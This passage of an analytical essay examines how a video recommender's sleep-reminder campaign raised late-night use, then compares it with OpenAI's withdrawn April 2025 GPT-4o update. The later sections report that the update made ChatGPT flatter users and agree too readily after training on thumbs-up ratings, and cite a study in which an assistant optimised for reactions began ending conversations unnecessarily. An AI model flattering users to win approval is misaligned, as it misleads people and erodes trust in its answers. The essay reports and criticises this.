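The 93% figure therefore overstates how much these people's own habits changed, but the extra time is large whatever their usual level. A 2.18% rise on 1.8 hours is about 2.4 minutes a day for each treated user, or nearly 15 minutes a day for each person reached. Over the eight days, one reminder video of about half a minute added almost two hours of use for each person reached. The daily increase after people saw it must have been larger, because the average includes the days before it appeared.

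Luo and colleagues describe the campaign as changing about 0.25% of a treated user's daily recommendations, or one in 400, which is the share on the day the reminder appears. Over the whole campaign, the share is one in 3,200 for a user who was reached and about one in 20,000 for the whole treatment group.

The system also already had evidence about users' interest in celebrity videos. It recommended about eight a day to the average user and about three a day to the fifth of users who had previously received the fewest. Over the eight days, the average user was shown the reminder and about 67 other celebrity videos. If the system gave each response equal weight, the response to the reminder would barely change its estimate of that user's interest. The reminder might count for more if the system learns about late-night tastes separately, or if people reacted to it unusually strongly, but the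 paper does not establish either.

Learning from many users at once does not explain the difference between the treatment and control groups. Thousands of responses to the reminders could change the system's predictions for a whole category of users, but both groups used the same model, so recommendations would have changed for both. The difference had to come from what the system learned about each person separately, and the boost had added only one video to each person's history.

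A small start could still grow if the reminder somehow kept a person watching for another half hour. The system would get dozens of new responses and could use them to choose better videos the next night. Most of the data in this feedback loop would come from the extra viewing, not from the celebrity video, and something else would have to explain the first extra half hour.

### Comparison with other exploration tests

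A test on Facebook's video service, Watch, shows how to separate the effect of showing users exploratory videos from the effect of learning from their responses. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) divided users into four groups. In two groups, about 6% of impressions were exploratory videos, by creators new to the user. One of these groups and one of the other two had a model trained partly on responses to such videos, while the remaining two had a model trained without them. The two training sets were the same size. The table shows the change in engagement over four weeks.

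| | Model trained without exploratory data | Model trained with exploratory data |
|---|---|---|
| No exploratory videos | Baseline | +0.28% |
| Exploratory videos | −0.53% | No significant change |

People engaged less with videos for which the system's predictions were uncertain, but what the system learned from those videos recovered about half of the lost engagement. With these two effects combined, overall engagement didn't detectably change, but users formed 3.5% more strong connections (repeated engagement within a set period) with creators.

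Compared with learning at Facebook Watch, the sleep campaign changed a share of recommendations more than a thousand times smaller, yet the 2.18% rise in total use was about eight times the rise in engagement at Facebook Watch. The comparison is rough because the measures and platforms differ, but gains on other video platforms also suggest that 2.18% is surprisingly large. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) calls a 1% improvement large in a test on a service with hundreds of millions of daily users. In *NEXT* (2026), a whole new method for finding unfamiliar but relevant videos raised watch time by 0.53%.

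The platform could test forced exploration directly by using the Facebook Watch design. For a random half of the people who see a reminder, engineers would remove their response to it from the data used for later recommendations. If late-night use rose just as much in that half, learning from responses to the reminder could not be the cause. Engineers could also boost an ordinary celebrity video for some users and a sleep reminder by an unknown person for others, to see whether the celebrity or the message matters.

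### Other explanations

Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion, novelty and the reminders' prominence would have short-lived effects, whereas late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks. But by then the effect had shrunk by about three-quarters, and about two-thirds of that decline came in the first week after the campaign. One would also expect a gradual fade like this from a habit, since someone who stays up later for a week may keep doing so for a while and then slowly return to normal.

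They reject habit as an explanation because it would repeat people's existing viewing patterns and could not explain the changes across 38 categories. This does not necessarily rule habit out, because the platform's ranking uses the time of day and people may want different things at 2 a.m. than at lunchtime. If the campaign led people to watch more at night, and night-time feeds contain more games and anime, the daily mix would shift towards games and anime even if the system had learned nothing new about anyone. The categories that appear in celebrity fans' feeds could also be the ones popular at night. Comparing both groups' recommendations at the same hour would test this, but the published comparison combines the whole day.

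Live viewing did not change, which counts against this explanation. If people had simply stayed on the app later, they might also have watched more live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control. Luo and colleagues cite the same result as evidence that the celebrities did not make people fonder of the platform in general. Habit and learning could also have worked together, if the reminder kept people on the app later for a few nights and the recommender then made the app more appealing on the following nights.

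Something other than the reminders might have affected the treatment group. The estimates for people reached assume that treated users who never saw a reminder behaved as they would have without the campaign. The check on people who stayed off the app at night supports this assumption for that group, but does not test it for people who used the app at night without getting a reminder. If the modified ranking changed their feeds in some other way, part of the increase would come from them, and the effect of a single reminder would be smaller than estimated.

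The reminder may have worked for some users. Among people who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, the treatment group spent about 2% less time on it at night than the control group. The difference was only borderline significant.

Luo and colleagues also argue that the campaign had little effect on the control group through the shared model, because only a tenth of users had the boost, it changed few recommendations, the platform updates its models in batches, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own history. Any spillover would probably have made the groups more alike, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds. They base these arguments on the design and did not test for spillovers using separate markets, as was done at Weixin. If the true effect was larger than the estimate, it is even harder to attribute to one reminder per person.

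The experiment is good evidence that the campaign increased late-night use and that the increase continued after the campaign ended. The recommender's learning probably contributed to the lasting change in people's feeds, but it is uncertain whether a neglected taste for celebrity videos started the process.

### The GPT-4o update

Companies also use people's reactions to train chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily.

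OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The weights on these signals affect what the model learns, much as the weights in a ranking score affect what a recommender shows. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

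Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have half the weight of the primary signal, the candid answer scores higher, 1.05 to 0.95. If they have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. These numbers are invented, but experiments confirm that users' ratings can favour flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers.

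People may choose flattery even after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people rated a deliberately objective assistant lower for satisfaction and trust than an ordinary one. The ordinary assistant had the highest average ratings on both, so more flattery does not always bring higher ratings.

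OpenAI had checked the April update in several ways before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, but none of those used for launch decisions specifically measured sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

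The company went ahead because users had responded positively. It completed the release on Friday 25 April and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that the A/B test also found users more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to prolong conversations and praise users. The most vocal users complained immediately after the release, but their complaints do not show that most users disliked it. The test may have measured average preferences correctly and still led OpenAI to release a version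 the company did not want.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because reverting to an older one would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help only if OpenAI measured satisfaction by something other than return visits, which had favoured the flattering version. In a later account, OpenAI announced more direct remedies. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to staff's hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results looked good. Return visits remained a goal, however.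 According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an internal memo in October 2025 called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How far the comparison goes

The GPT-4o update resembles the Bing and YouTube cases, in which a new version of a product raised an easily measured proxy for the wrong reason. OpenAI's A/B test could not reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the model.

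*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) shows how this can happen when engineers increase the weight on such a signal. They trained a chat assistant to earn "Love" reactions and compared three versions in a live test, with at least a million prompts each. The more weight the reactions had in training, the more of them the assistant received, especially in role-play, companionship and conversations about relationships. But the version with the most weight, which would have looked like the best of the three by its rate of Love reactions alone, also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

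The similarity to the sleep campaign is weaker. The platform's recommender kept learning from people's behaviour during and after the campaign, and its recommendations stayed different after the boost ended. OpenAI collected ratings, trained a model on them and then released it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it retrained the model on users' reactions during the few days the model was available, so the flattery did not come from a feedback loop after the launch.

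Some language-model products now work more like recommenders. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, says it can retrain its model on users' behaviour and release the new version in about five hours. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the assistant's edits remained in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether users keep an edit is probably a better sign of its usefulness than an immediate thumbs-up, though they may also keep bad code they have not checked.

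Recommenders also differ from chatbots in relying on other people to make what they show, and those producers may take months to adapt to a new ranking. A chatbot writes its own answers, so a change in training can alter what every user gets on the day of release. ChatGPT's exaggerated praise may also have been easier to notice because many users got it at once and could compare examples in public. Each person on a video platform sees a different feed and cannot easily tell that it contains 4% more games than it otherwise would.

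Undoing the change is also easier for a chatbot. OpenAI could restore an earlier model for everyone in about a day, although that did not undo any effect on the people who had used the new one. The video platform removed its boost when the campaign ended, but late-night use stayed higher. To reverse what the recommender had learned, engineers would have to find and discount each person's response to the reminder and the weeks of extra viewing that followed it. If people had also got used to staying up late, even that would not return their viewing to its earlier level.
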